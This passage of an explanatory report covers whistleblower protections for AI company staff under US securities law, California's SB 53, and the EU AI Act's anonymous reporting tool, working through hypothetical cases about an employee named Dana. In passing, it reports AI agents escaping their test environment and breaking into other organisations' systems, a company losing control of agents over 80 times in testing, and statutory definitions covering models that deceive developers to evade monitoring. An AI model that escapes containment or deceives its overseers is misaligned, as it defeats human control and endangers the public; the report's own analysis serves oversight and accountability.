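Suppose Dana's privately owned company is trying to raise $2 billion. It tells investors that its next model has passed every safety test and will go on sale in March. Two weeks earlier, Dana's team found that the model gives beginners working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The head of research replied by email that the release would have to wait at least a year, but nobody tells the investors about the finding or the delay.

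The SEC program was made for tips like this. The claim about the tests is false, the email shows that a senior manager knew, and a year without income from the model would affect what an investor would pay for the shares. If the SEC brought a successful case and collected $40 million, Dana could receive 10% to 30% of it, or $4 million to $12 million.

Her case would be weaker if the company had told investors nothing about safety tests or a release date. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence alone does not violate the part of the main antifraud rule on misleading statements. Generally, the company must have said something that is misleading without the missing fact.

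Now suppose the company's offering documents truthfully tell investors that the model can help a beginner make a pathogen, that users can get around the safeguards, and that the company will release the model in March anyway. The investors think the profits justify the risk and buy the shares.

The public is in more danger than in the first example, because the company is about to release the model. But the company has disclosed everything to its investors, so the SEC has no obvious violation to pursue, and Dana would have no realistic chance of an award. If she knew about the full disclosure, she would also find it hard to show that she reasonably believed she was reporting a securities violation, which Dodd-Frank requires for protection from retaliation.

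The two examples differ only in what the company told its investors and when it meant to release the model. The SEC (2026) says it filed 348 enforcement actions in the 2026 fiscal year and prioritized fraud, market manipulation, and violations that undermine companies' disclosures and financial reports. An SEC official can take Dana's pathogen test seriously as evidence that the company lied to investors, but has no authority to stop a model's release on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

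Dana's job might affect her award even in the first example. If her main duties were in compliance or internal audit, the SEC would normally refuse to pay her for what she learned through them. Exceptions include cases where she reasonably believes that reporting is necessary to prevent substantial financial harm to investors, and cases where 120 days have passed since she told her supervisor or the company's chief legal or compliance officer what she knew. It is unclear whether testing models for dangerous abilities counts as compliance work. A company that had promised regulators to run such tests could argue that it does.

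### What changes when an AI company goes public

Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. The filing alone changes little for its employees, but a stock market listing brings a company under the whistleblower provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

A listed company's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee its accounts, must give employees a confidential and anonymous way to report concerns about questionable accounting or auditing. Most American employers have no legal duty to provide such a channel. The duty covers only accounting and auditing. An engineer could use the channel to report that the company was hiding the cost of training its models to make its profits look larger, but the company would not have to accept a report that its misuse monitoring had failed unless the failure affected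 the accounts. Many companies take other complaints through the same hotline.

The second change is protection from retaliation, which does not depend on going to the SEC first. Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who tells a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress about conduct she reasonably believes is securities fraud, certain other frauds, or a violation of SEC rules. Somers's complaint to his managers could have qualified. An employee who loses her job has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can take the case to federal court if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of her complaint. She can win back her job and lost pay, and her employer can't force her into arbitration. But she has to file under her own name, and the department notifies the employer.

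A listing also requires the company to publish regular reports, so employees will have many more statements to compare with what they see at work. But those reports include long lists of risks, and the more frankly a company warns investors that its models might cause a catastrophe, the harder it is for a whistleblower to accuse it of hiding the danger.

In 2021, in a case about a data leak at Google's parent company, Alphabet, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. Suppose Dana's employer is listed and writes in its annual report that its monitoring "could" fail, although managers know that it has just been down for three weeks. If investors would consider the outage important, Dana has a securities violation to report to the SEC through a lawyer, and Sarbanes-Oxley would protect her if she raised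 it with her manager instead. If the annual report described the outage accurately, she would probably have neither a securities violation to report nor the protection that comes with reporting one.

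## California's anonymous reporting channel inside AI companies: SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI employees who report a dangerous model, even if their company hasn't broken the law or misled investors. It also requires the largest AI companies to run an internal channel through which safety staff can report problems anonymously.

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires only large "frontier developers" to provide an anonymous reporting channel. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. That count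 was probably too low, since companies rarely publish how much computing they use. Anthropic had released a compliance plan for the Act a month earlier, and both Anthropic and Google easily pass the revenue test.

### What the company must provide

The channel is for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include losing control of a model, with someone killed or injured as a result, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

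A covered employee can use the channel to report a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines narrowly, or a violation by the company of the Act's transparency rules. Those rules require a large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, avoid misleading the public about it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

Suppose Dana tests models at a large frontier developer. She finds that a new model gives expert help with making a nerve agent, and the company plans to release it anyway. The Act sets out what happens next:

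1. Dana reports the finding without giving her name. She needs only good faith, so it is enough that she sincerely believes her information indicates a danger of this kind.
2. Every month, the company must update her on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
3. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.
4. If Dana has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company has no duty to share the report with that person.

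The last rule removes the company's duty to show the report to an accused officer or director, but it does not forbid the company to do so. It does not cover anyone else, so if Dana accuses the head of her research group, who is neither an officer nor a director, nothing in the Act keeps the report from him.

To send monthly updates to someone who reported anonymously, the company needs a channel such as an online mailbox that the person opens with a code. The Act requires only a "reasonable" process and does not specify a channel. LawAI worries that a company could put the process in the hands of its in-house lawyers, who work for the company and not for the person reporting.

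The quarterly reports make it harder for a manager to hide a complaint, but they also show the details to more people, some of whom may recognize who reported them. The Act does not expressly prohibit a company from trying to identify the reporter, and LawAI thinks companies will often succeed, especially if they open the channel only to covered employees. If Dana's company has 3,000 employees and 60 of them are covered, her anonymity set is at most 60, or five if only five of those 60 saw the nerve-agent test.

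The Act also doesn't require companies to publish the rules of their channels, so outsiders can't easily compare them. OpenAI, which already had its anonymous hotline, published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. That year, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to let staff anonymously notify the executive in charge of the policy about possible breaches.

### Which employees the law protects

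Employees without access to the channel can still be protected from retaliation. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects every employee who reports a violation of law, which now includes violations of SB 53. Only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

| | Any employee, under section 1102.5 | Covered employee, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What she can report | A violation of any law, including SB 53 | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules |
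| To whom | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate |
| What she must believe | Reasonable cause to believe there is a violation | Reasonable cause to believe there is a danger or a violation |
| Right to an anonymous internal channel | None | Yes, at a large frontier developer |

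Nobody yet knows how many people are covered employees, and a court may have to decide. LawAI points out that one kind of critical safety incident is unauthorized access to model weights that causes a loss of property. A broad reading of "covered employee" would therefore include anyone who works on information security, because they are responsible for the risk of such an incident. A narrow reading might include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophes.

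The company must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by sending each of them one every year and having them acknowledge it. If the company sends Dana an individual notice, she has good evidence that it considers her covered, while a workplace poster is much weaker evidence.

Neither law protects contractors, although LawAI notes that AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous abilities. A contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that she is really an employee. Ganz and Koch report that the legislature cut protection for outside testing organizations at the last minute, so an AI company can use a nondisclosure agreement to stop them from warning a regulator, or even the company's own board.

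### How large the danger must be

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
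- escape the control of its developer or user

Suppose the tests show that Dana's model can attack a hospital network on its own. She can report a catastrophic risk if she reasonably believes that one attack could kill or seriously injure 60 patients, but not if the likely toll is 40 patients and the damage is far below $1 billion. If a criminal would have to direct the attack, she probably cannot report it as a catastrophic risk even if 500 patients were in danger, because a human would be overseeing the model. Ten separate attacks that each injured ten patients would probably not count either.

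In the case of the 40 patients, Dana would need to point to a violation of law. If the company's published plan promises not to release a model that can attack hospitals, releasing one would violate the rule that a large developer must follow its own plan. Dana or any of her colleagues could report that violation under section 1102.5 without having to estimate casualties.

The Act also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, which could matter to someone who builds models for the military. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that lawful government activity can still harm people, as the atomic bomb tests in Nevada did.

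The Act lets a covered employee report a danger before anyone has been hurt. Its whistleblower provisions use the list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, to determine who is a covered employee. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, treated it as the list of things an employee may report, and so overstated these thresholds when it wrote that in most cases the Act protects employees only after someone has been hurt.

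### Reporting to the state or federal government

A covered employee can go to California's Attorney General or to a federal authority without trying the internal channel first. The Act does not define "federal authority", and LawAI and Luskin doubt that the term clearly includes members of Congress. An employee who went to a senator, as the OpenAI whistleblowers did in 2024, might therefore not have SB 53's protection.

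She can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which predates SB 53. Neither SB 53 nor the hotline law requires her to give her name, but neither entitles her to a mailbox or monthly updates, so if she stays anonymous she may never learn what happened to her report. The company's own channel therefore gives her a more definite right to anonymity than the state does.

If an employee gives her name, the protection of her identity is limited. LawAI writes that the outside routes have no confidentiality requirements, but the hotline law requires officials to keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential "during the initial review" (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*). The law has no rule for what happens afterwards.

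SB 53 lets the Attorney General share covered employees' reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Before sharing them, the office must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the Act does not list the employee's own safety. The Act exempts the reports from California's public records law, so neither a journalist nor the employee's company can get them with a records request.

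Dana could also report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which collects reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public. The Act requires the office's form to cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not require the form to collect the reporter's identity. But the office must review only the reports from companies; it "may" review those from the public. The form is also limited to incidents, so it is not the place for a warning about the untested risks of a future release.

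From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality, which may be difficult in the early years. If the office received three reports and all of them concerned nerve agents, even a one-line summary could reveal to a company that one of its few chemical weapons specialists had made a report. The annual report does not have to include other employees' disclosures under section 1102.5.

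### When a sincere belief is not enough

Dana can use the anonymous channel if she reports in good faith, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she had reasonable cause to believe what she reported. LawAI points out that an employee can therefore use the channel as the Act intends and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes her.

Suppose a colleague tells Dana that the new model gave expert answers in a nerve-agent test. She believes him and reports it that afternoon without checking the test log. She could have opened the log in a minute, and it shows that the answers were useless. She acted in good faith, but a court could well find that a reasonable person in her position would have looked at the log.

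Now suppose Dana has no access to the log and her colleague ran the test himself. He misread the results, but she had no way of knowing that. A reasonable person would probably have believed him, so SB 53 would protect her even though her report was wrong.

An employee needs reasonable grounds, not proof. LawAI considers this standard fairly friendly to whistleblowers, and section 1102.5 uses it too. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, overstated the test by telling the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. But the standard is harder to apply to a catastrophe that has never happened than to a missing invoice. An engineer may have good evidence that a model is dangerous but no good way to estimate whether it could hurt 30 people or 300.

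### Proving that the company knew

If the company dismisses Dana and she sues, section 1102.6 of the Labor Code sets the order of proof for claims under section 1102.5. SB 53 has the same rule for covered employees:

1. Dana must show that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. She has to convince the court only that this is more likely than not, and the report need not be the main reason.
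2. If she succeeds, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. It needs "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a considerably higher standard.

This is much better for employees than the usual approach in American employment cases, where the employee has to show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. In 2022 the California Supreme Court confirmed that Wallen Lawson, a paint salesman, did not have to disprove his employer's explanation for dismissing him. Lawson had complained anonymously to the company's ethics hotline that his supervisor wanted him to mix paint in the wrong shades so the company would not have to buy back unsold stock. The company later dismissed him, citing his performance.

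An anonymous reporter may never reach the second step, because she first has to show that the people who dismissed her knew or suspected she wrote the report. Lawson had also told his supervisor directly that he would not take part, which gave him evidence that a purely anonymous reporter lacks. If Dana's manager testifies that he had no idea the report was hers, she will need evidence to contradict him, such as messages in which managers discussed who wrote it. A dismissal two weeks after the report would look suspicious, but the timing is weak evidence unless she can show that her managers connected the report to her.

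Section 1102.5 expressly forbids an employer to punish someone because it believes she has reported a violation or may do so. SB 53 bans retaliation only "for disclosing" information. Suppose the company fires Omar, who works beside Dana, because it wrongly believes he wrote the report about the nerve agent. If the report was about a violation of law, Omar can sue under section 1102.5. If it was about a catastrophic risk that broke no law, he has a harder case, because he disclosed nothing. He could argue that SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally, and that employees will be afraid to report anything if a company can legally punish anyone it suspects.

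Section 1102.5 also protects an employee whose family member has reported something or is "perceived to have" done so, according to LaborLawCenter's *CA Whistleblowers Protection*, a copy of the state's workplace notice. SB 53 has no such provision for reports of catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks this could discourage people from reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

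Dana can protect herself better if she is willing to give up her anonymity in time. If she sees signs that the company has identified her, she can write to her manager that she made the report and repeat its contents. The company can then no longer deny knowing that she made it. Unlike the Dodd-Frank Act, SB 53 does not require her to have contacted the government first, since a report to a superior counts. But if she has misread the signs, she will have revealed her identity to her employer.

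The October dismissals at OpenAI show how the two steps would work for people who had not hidden their identities. To use SB 53, the three would have to be covered employees and point to a protected report. Korbak's conversations with METR would probably not qualify, because METR, a private nonprofit, is not on the Act's list of recipients. A concern he raised with a manager could qualify. If he showed that it contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway for breaking its information rules. That might be difficult if, as the three wrote, the company was still developing those rules at the time.

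### What a company pays for retaliation

The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes. A large developer that breaks the Act's transparency rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious threat to the employer. The California Department of Industrial Relations says that under section 1102.5, the employer may have to restore her job and benefits and pay her lost wages. SB 53 adds attorney's fees if she wins. LawAI reads the Act as giving covered employees the ordinary Labor Code remedies. Luskin is less sure, because the Act does not specify what permanent relief or damages they can get, and she expects companies to litigate the point.

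SB 53 also lets Dana ask for a temporary order before trial, such as one that stops the company from dismissing her. She has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the judge must consider whether refusing the order would frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force while the company appeals. But the company receives notice of the request, and she would have to meet California's strict test to keep her name out of the public file.

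### How the bill changed in September 2025

Earlier versions of the bill protected more people. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill then protected any employee of a covered developer who reported a critical risk, and it opened the anonymous channel to all employees. It also covered cyberattacks generally, whether or not the model acted without human oversight. The final law is broader in one respect, because it sets a lower threshold for the number of people at risk, which the April version put at more than 100.

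Most of the cuts to the whistleblower provisions came in the first days of September, shortly before the final votes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists them among changes made "to address opposition concerns". The legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, limited several kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty for breaking the transparency rules from $10 million to $1 million.

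It is not clear who asked for which change. A spokesman for Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

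Wiener called protecting reports of lawful but unsafe practices "a very bold new step". The San Francisco Public Press responded that whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railroads already protect such reports, and also cover contractors. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, had backed an early draft of the bill and called its later narrowing "concerning".

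Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that if too many people were protected, more of them might use the protection unfairly against the companies, and that the labs had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. His first point has some merit, since even a weak retaliation claim costs money to defend against. The second is less convincing because SB 53 protects only reports to government officials and certain people inside the company, so the same protection would not have covered a contractor who gave secrets to a rival or a newspaper.

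### The first year

There is no public count of how often employees have used the new channels. Internal reports stay inside the companies, and reports to the Attorney General are exempt from the public records law. Ganz and Koch wrote that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert. Without that expertise, officials would struggle to act on a report about a test result.

The office has also been willing to act against a leading lab. After the attack on Hugging Face, it opened a formal investigation of OpenAI and served the company with a subpoena on September 29, 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's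 Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither is a whistleblower law, and the case concerns the attacks, not how OpenAI treated its staff.

The lawsuit also shows why the state needs insiders. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. An employee who had worked on those tests could tell the office which records to ask for.

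SB 53 might not have protected a covered employee who warned the Attorney General before the attack that agents could escape from their test environment. She would have needed reasonable cause to believe that a single escape could hurt more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Any employee, covered or not, who knew that OpenAI was misleading the public about how it controlled catastrophic risks could have reported that as a violation of law.

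### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which take effect on January 1, 2027. Employees of companies subject to New York's RAISE Act will rely on the state's existing whistleblower law, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, has no 50-casualty threshold, and covers many independent contractors. But an employee who goes to a public agency must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer first, which makes it harder to stay anonymous. There are exceptions, including for imminent and serious danger. Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits of large frontier developers every year from 2028, which may uncover some failures without a whistleblower. Insiders there can also use the state's general whistleblower law, which requires only that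 they report in good faith. It might have protected Dana's lunchtime report if she had worked in Illinois.

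## The European Union's anonymous reporting tool for the AI Act

In November 2025 the European Union opened an online tool that lets people at AI companies report to a regulator without giving their names and lets the regulator write back. The regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that enforces the AI Act against the makers of the leading models. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls the tool the first channel of its kind in the world. AIWI advised the office on the tool's policies, so it is not a neutral judge.

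### Who can report, and about what

The tool is for people with a professional connection to the company they are reporting. Commission guidance, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), lists current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members. AIWI says contractors and suppliers can use it too, so it would be open to the outside model testers whom California's SB 53 leaves out.

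A report can concern any company that provides a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, or an AI system that the AI Office supervises directly. Under amendments from July 2026, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these systems are mainly those that a company builds on its own model, and AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. A start-up that builds a chatbot on another company's model usually answers to national authorities instead.

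The breaches that people can report include those of the Act's rules on prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The rules on general-purpose models matter most for safety staff. They require companies to evaluate their most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", and to reduce the risks they find. Companies must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

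An employee can report a breach of these duties without estimating how many people might be hurt, which she would have to do to report a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The Commission also invites information about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". But the law protects her from retaliation only if she reports a breach of EU law or reasonably believes she is doing so.

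It can be hard to tell whether the Act applies. According to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. In a guide to EU whistleblower law for AI staff, Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether an employee would be protected for reporting a risk that came only from a company's internal use of a model.

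### How officials question someone they cannot name

The AI Office has promised to handle reports on a fixed timetable, which Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, sets out:

1. The reporter describes the problem in any official EU language and attaches any documents she has. She can leave out her name.
2. The office confirms within seven working days that it has received the report.
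3. Within 14 working days, it tells her whether it has the power to deal with the case.
4. Officials put their questions in an encrypted inbox on the tool's website. She logs in, reads them and answers without identifying herself.
5. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, the office tells her how it has followed up.

If Dana, the invented engineer, reports the monitoring outage through the EU's tool, officials can ask her which logs to request. She can answer them directly, whereas the SEC's program uses a lawyer as the go-between. But each answer may shrink the group of people who could be the source. If she says she noticed the outage while preparing a particular report, and the company later learns this, it may work out who she is.

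Some reporters will choose to give their names. According to AIWI, only three members of staff receive reports, and they need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI adds that it cannot verify these protections in practice.

The office also runs two channels that require a name. The European Commission states that its AI Act Complaint Tool "is not an anonymous reporting channel" and that people must give their contact details so that officials can assess the complaint. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* describes the other channel, which takes signed forms from companies that build products on someone else's model.

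| | Whistleblower tool | Complaint tool | Downstream channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | People professionally connected to the company | Any person or organization | Companies that build on another company's general-purpose model |
| Is a name required? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it cover the duties of general-purpose model providers? | Yes | No | Yes, and nothing else |

An employee who picks the complaint tool by mistake would identify herself on a form that does not cover most of what a model's safety team sees. On the downstream channel, the Commission keeps the complainant's personal data for ten years after closing the file, and the accused company can see the file to defend itself, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

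Anonymous reports can also end up in a case file. When the AI Office takes action over a system it supervises directly, the company has a right to see the file. That right excludes confidential information and the office's internal documents, but the office may disclose whatever it needs to prove a breach, which could include details that help identify the reporter.

### What the Whistleblower Directive protects

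The tool can keep an employee's name from her employer, but it can't stop the employer from dismissing someone it suspects of using it. Protection from retaliation comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive. A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws, so an employee who loses her job in Dublin sues under Irish law.

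The Directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report. The reporter must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the Directive covers it. She can report conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without violating its wording, and she can go to the authorities without telling her employer first.

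Article 16 prohibits revealing who made a report to anyone beyond the staff authorized to handle it, unless the person who made it explicitly agrees. This also applies to any information from which someone could deduce her identity. In Dana's case, that would include a detail about the outage that only she and one colleague knew.

There is an exception for investigations by national authorities and for court proceedings, including when the accused need the information to defend themselves. EU or national law must require the disclosure, and that requirement must be necessary and proportionate. The authority must warn the reporter first and explain its reasons in writing, unless the warning would jeopardize the investigation or proceedings.

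These duties fall on member states, but the AI Office is an EU body. AIWI says the office voluntarily committed to the same standard. Member states must penalize people who breach a reporter's confidentiality, but it is less clear what would happen to an AI Office official who did so.

Article 6 of the Directive lets each member state decide whether companies and national authorities must accept anonymous reports. One country's regulator may ignore an unsigned report that another country's regulator would have to investigate. Companies with 50 or more workers must have a confidential internal channel, but the Directive does not require that channel to accept anonymous reports, whereas SB 53 requires large frontier developers to accept them. If an employer identifies and punishes someone who reported anonymously, she has the same right to protection as someone who signed her report.

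In court she has to prove that she made the report and that she suffered harm, such as a dismissal, a bad reference or a place on an industry blacklist. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Unlike in California, she does not have to show that her managers knew the report was hers. If a manager says he didn't know who made the report, the employer still has to justify the dismissal, although a court that believes him may be more willing to accept the employer's reasons.

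To benefit from this rule, she has to say that she made the report, which ends her anonymity. She should keep access to her inbox on the tool, because the messages there may be her best proof.

Under the Directive, a reporter is not liable for breaking a nondisclosure agreement or revealing a trade secret if she reasonably believed this was necessary to expose a breach. She can still face prosecution if she committed a separate crime to get the information. An employer cannot make her sign these rights away or limit them through an arbitration agreement like OpenAI's.

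People named in a report keep the presumption of innocence and can see their file, and the authorities must protect their identities during the investigation. Member states must also penalize anyone who knowingly reports false information.

### When a reporter can go public

National authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. If they miss the deadline for feedback, the reporter may be able to go to the public. Article 15 protects her if any of these conditions is met:

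- She reported to the authorities, and neither they nor her employer, if she told it first, took appropriate action in time.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because they are colluding with the company.

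The Directive treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority, so someone who reports to the AI Office and hears nothing for three months would probably be protected if they then went to the press. But Koivula and Koch warn that member states have implemented this part of the Directive differently, and often allow public disclosure only as a last resort. SB 53 has no similar protection for people who go to the press.

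### Article 87 and the gap before August 2026

The Directive covers breaches of a long list of EU laws that does not include the AI Act. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. But Article 87 took effect only on August 2, 2026, more than eight months after the tool opened.

During those months, the Commission told potential reporters that the law would not protect them if their employer retaliated against them for breaking a nondisclosure agreement to report a breach of the AI Act. This left early users exposed, as Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted, and anonymity was the only protection many of them had.

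Some could rely on the Directive anyway. The Commission pointed out that the Directive already covered some AI-related problems involving product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). For example, an engineer who found that a chatbot was revealing users' private conversations could have reported a breach of data protection law. AIWI argued that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, so the Directive covered it from the start. This is doubtful, because the Directive protects reports about product safety only if they concern the laws listed in its annex.

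Article 87 does not mention people who used the tool early. If someone reported in March 2026 and her employer dismissed her for it in September, a court would have to decide whether she was protected.

In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, which postponed parts of the AI Act. It left Article 87 and its start date unchanged, so protection began on August 2 as planned. But it delayed the main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. This limits what people can report, because a company does not breach those duties by ignoring them before they start.

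National law creates more uncertainty. By July 2025 every member state had passed a law to implement the Directive, according to Koivula and Koch. But the Commission had found in 2024 that several of these laws needed improvement, including in the breaches they covered and the protection they gave against retaliation. Koivula and Koch also expected that some countries might be late in adding the AI Act to their laws.

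If a country's law protects only reports about a fixed list of EU rules, and the AI Act isn't on the list, an employee could argue that Article 87 protects her anyway, because the AI Act is a regulation and applies without a national law. Her employer could reply that Article 87 only refers to a directive, which a private company does not have to obey until a national law implements it.

### One reporter in Dublin and one in San Francisco

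Suppose Dana works for a lab in San Francisco, and her colleague Niamh works in its Dublin office under an Irish contract. The lab sells one of its most advanced models in Europe and has told the AI Office that only 12 people can copy the model's weights. Dana and Niamh each discover that the actual number is 400.

Both can report this through the tool without giving their names. Koivula and Koch use inadequate cybersecurity for such a model as their example of a breach an employee could report, and AIWI says people outside the EU can use the tool. If the weights belonged to an experimental model that the lab had never released, the company could argue that the Act did not yet apply.

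The company works out who sent the reports and dismisses both women. Niamh can sue in Ireland. Once she proves that she made the report and lost her job, the company has to justify the dismissal. Irish whistleblower law protects reports about breaches of legal obligations in general, so her protection does not depend on whether Ireland has added the AI Act to a list of covered laws.

Koivula and Koch think Niamh would have had the strongest protection if she had gone to a national authority, which could pass the case to Brussels. But in mid-2025 Ireland had not yet named a regulator to receive whistleblower reports about AI, so she would have had to use the country's general whistleblowing office, the Office of the Protected Disclosures Commissioner.

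Dana has no protection under EU law, because California law governs her employment. California law does not help much either, because Section 1102.5 does not cover breaches of foreign law such as the AI Act, and SB 53 does not protect reports to a foreign regulator.

Sending documents is also riskier for Dana than for Niamh. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers disclosures to American officials but not to officials in Brussels, so Dana should get legal advice before she attaches the lab's access records.

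Dana's employer may have promised not to retaliate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the chapter's commitment not to punish anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they learned through work for the company. The wording is not limited to people in Europe. But the companies made this commitment to the EU, not to Dana, so she probably could not use it to get her job back.

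She would be safer if she also reported in the United States. If the lab's published safety plan promises strict control over its weights, she can report to the Attorney General that the lab is violating SB 53. If the lab misled investors about its security, she can go to the SEC, and AIWI notes that she would not automatically lose the SEC's protection by also reporting to the AI Office. To win a retaliation case, though, she would have to show that the company dismissed her for one of her American reports and not for her report to the AI Office.

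Whether an employee is protected depends partly on the contract. In Koivula and Koch's reading, Niamh would keep her protection if she moved to San Francisco on her Irish contract, and an employee working in Dublin under an American contract would also have protection.

### Use and enforcement

The number of people who have used the tool does not appear to be public. The law firm Freshfields warned employers that the tool may increase their legal and reputational risks, and advised them to encourage staff to use internal channels. The Directive also favors internal reporting, but only where the company can deal with the problem effectively and the person reporting sees no risk of retaliation.

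When the tool opened, AIWI wrote that the AI Office had yet to prove it could enforce the law. The office has few people to enforce it. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, fewer than a third of its staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models.

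The office has started to use its new powers. On August 24, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organizations' systems, including the attack on Hugging Face. The office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient.

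Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so the company could try to rely on the exemption for testing. An employee who reports such an incident could still be protected, because she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the Act applies. Her employer would find it hard to show that her belief was unreasonable when experts disagree.

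## The proposed federal law: the AI Whistleblower Protection Act

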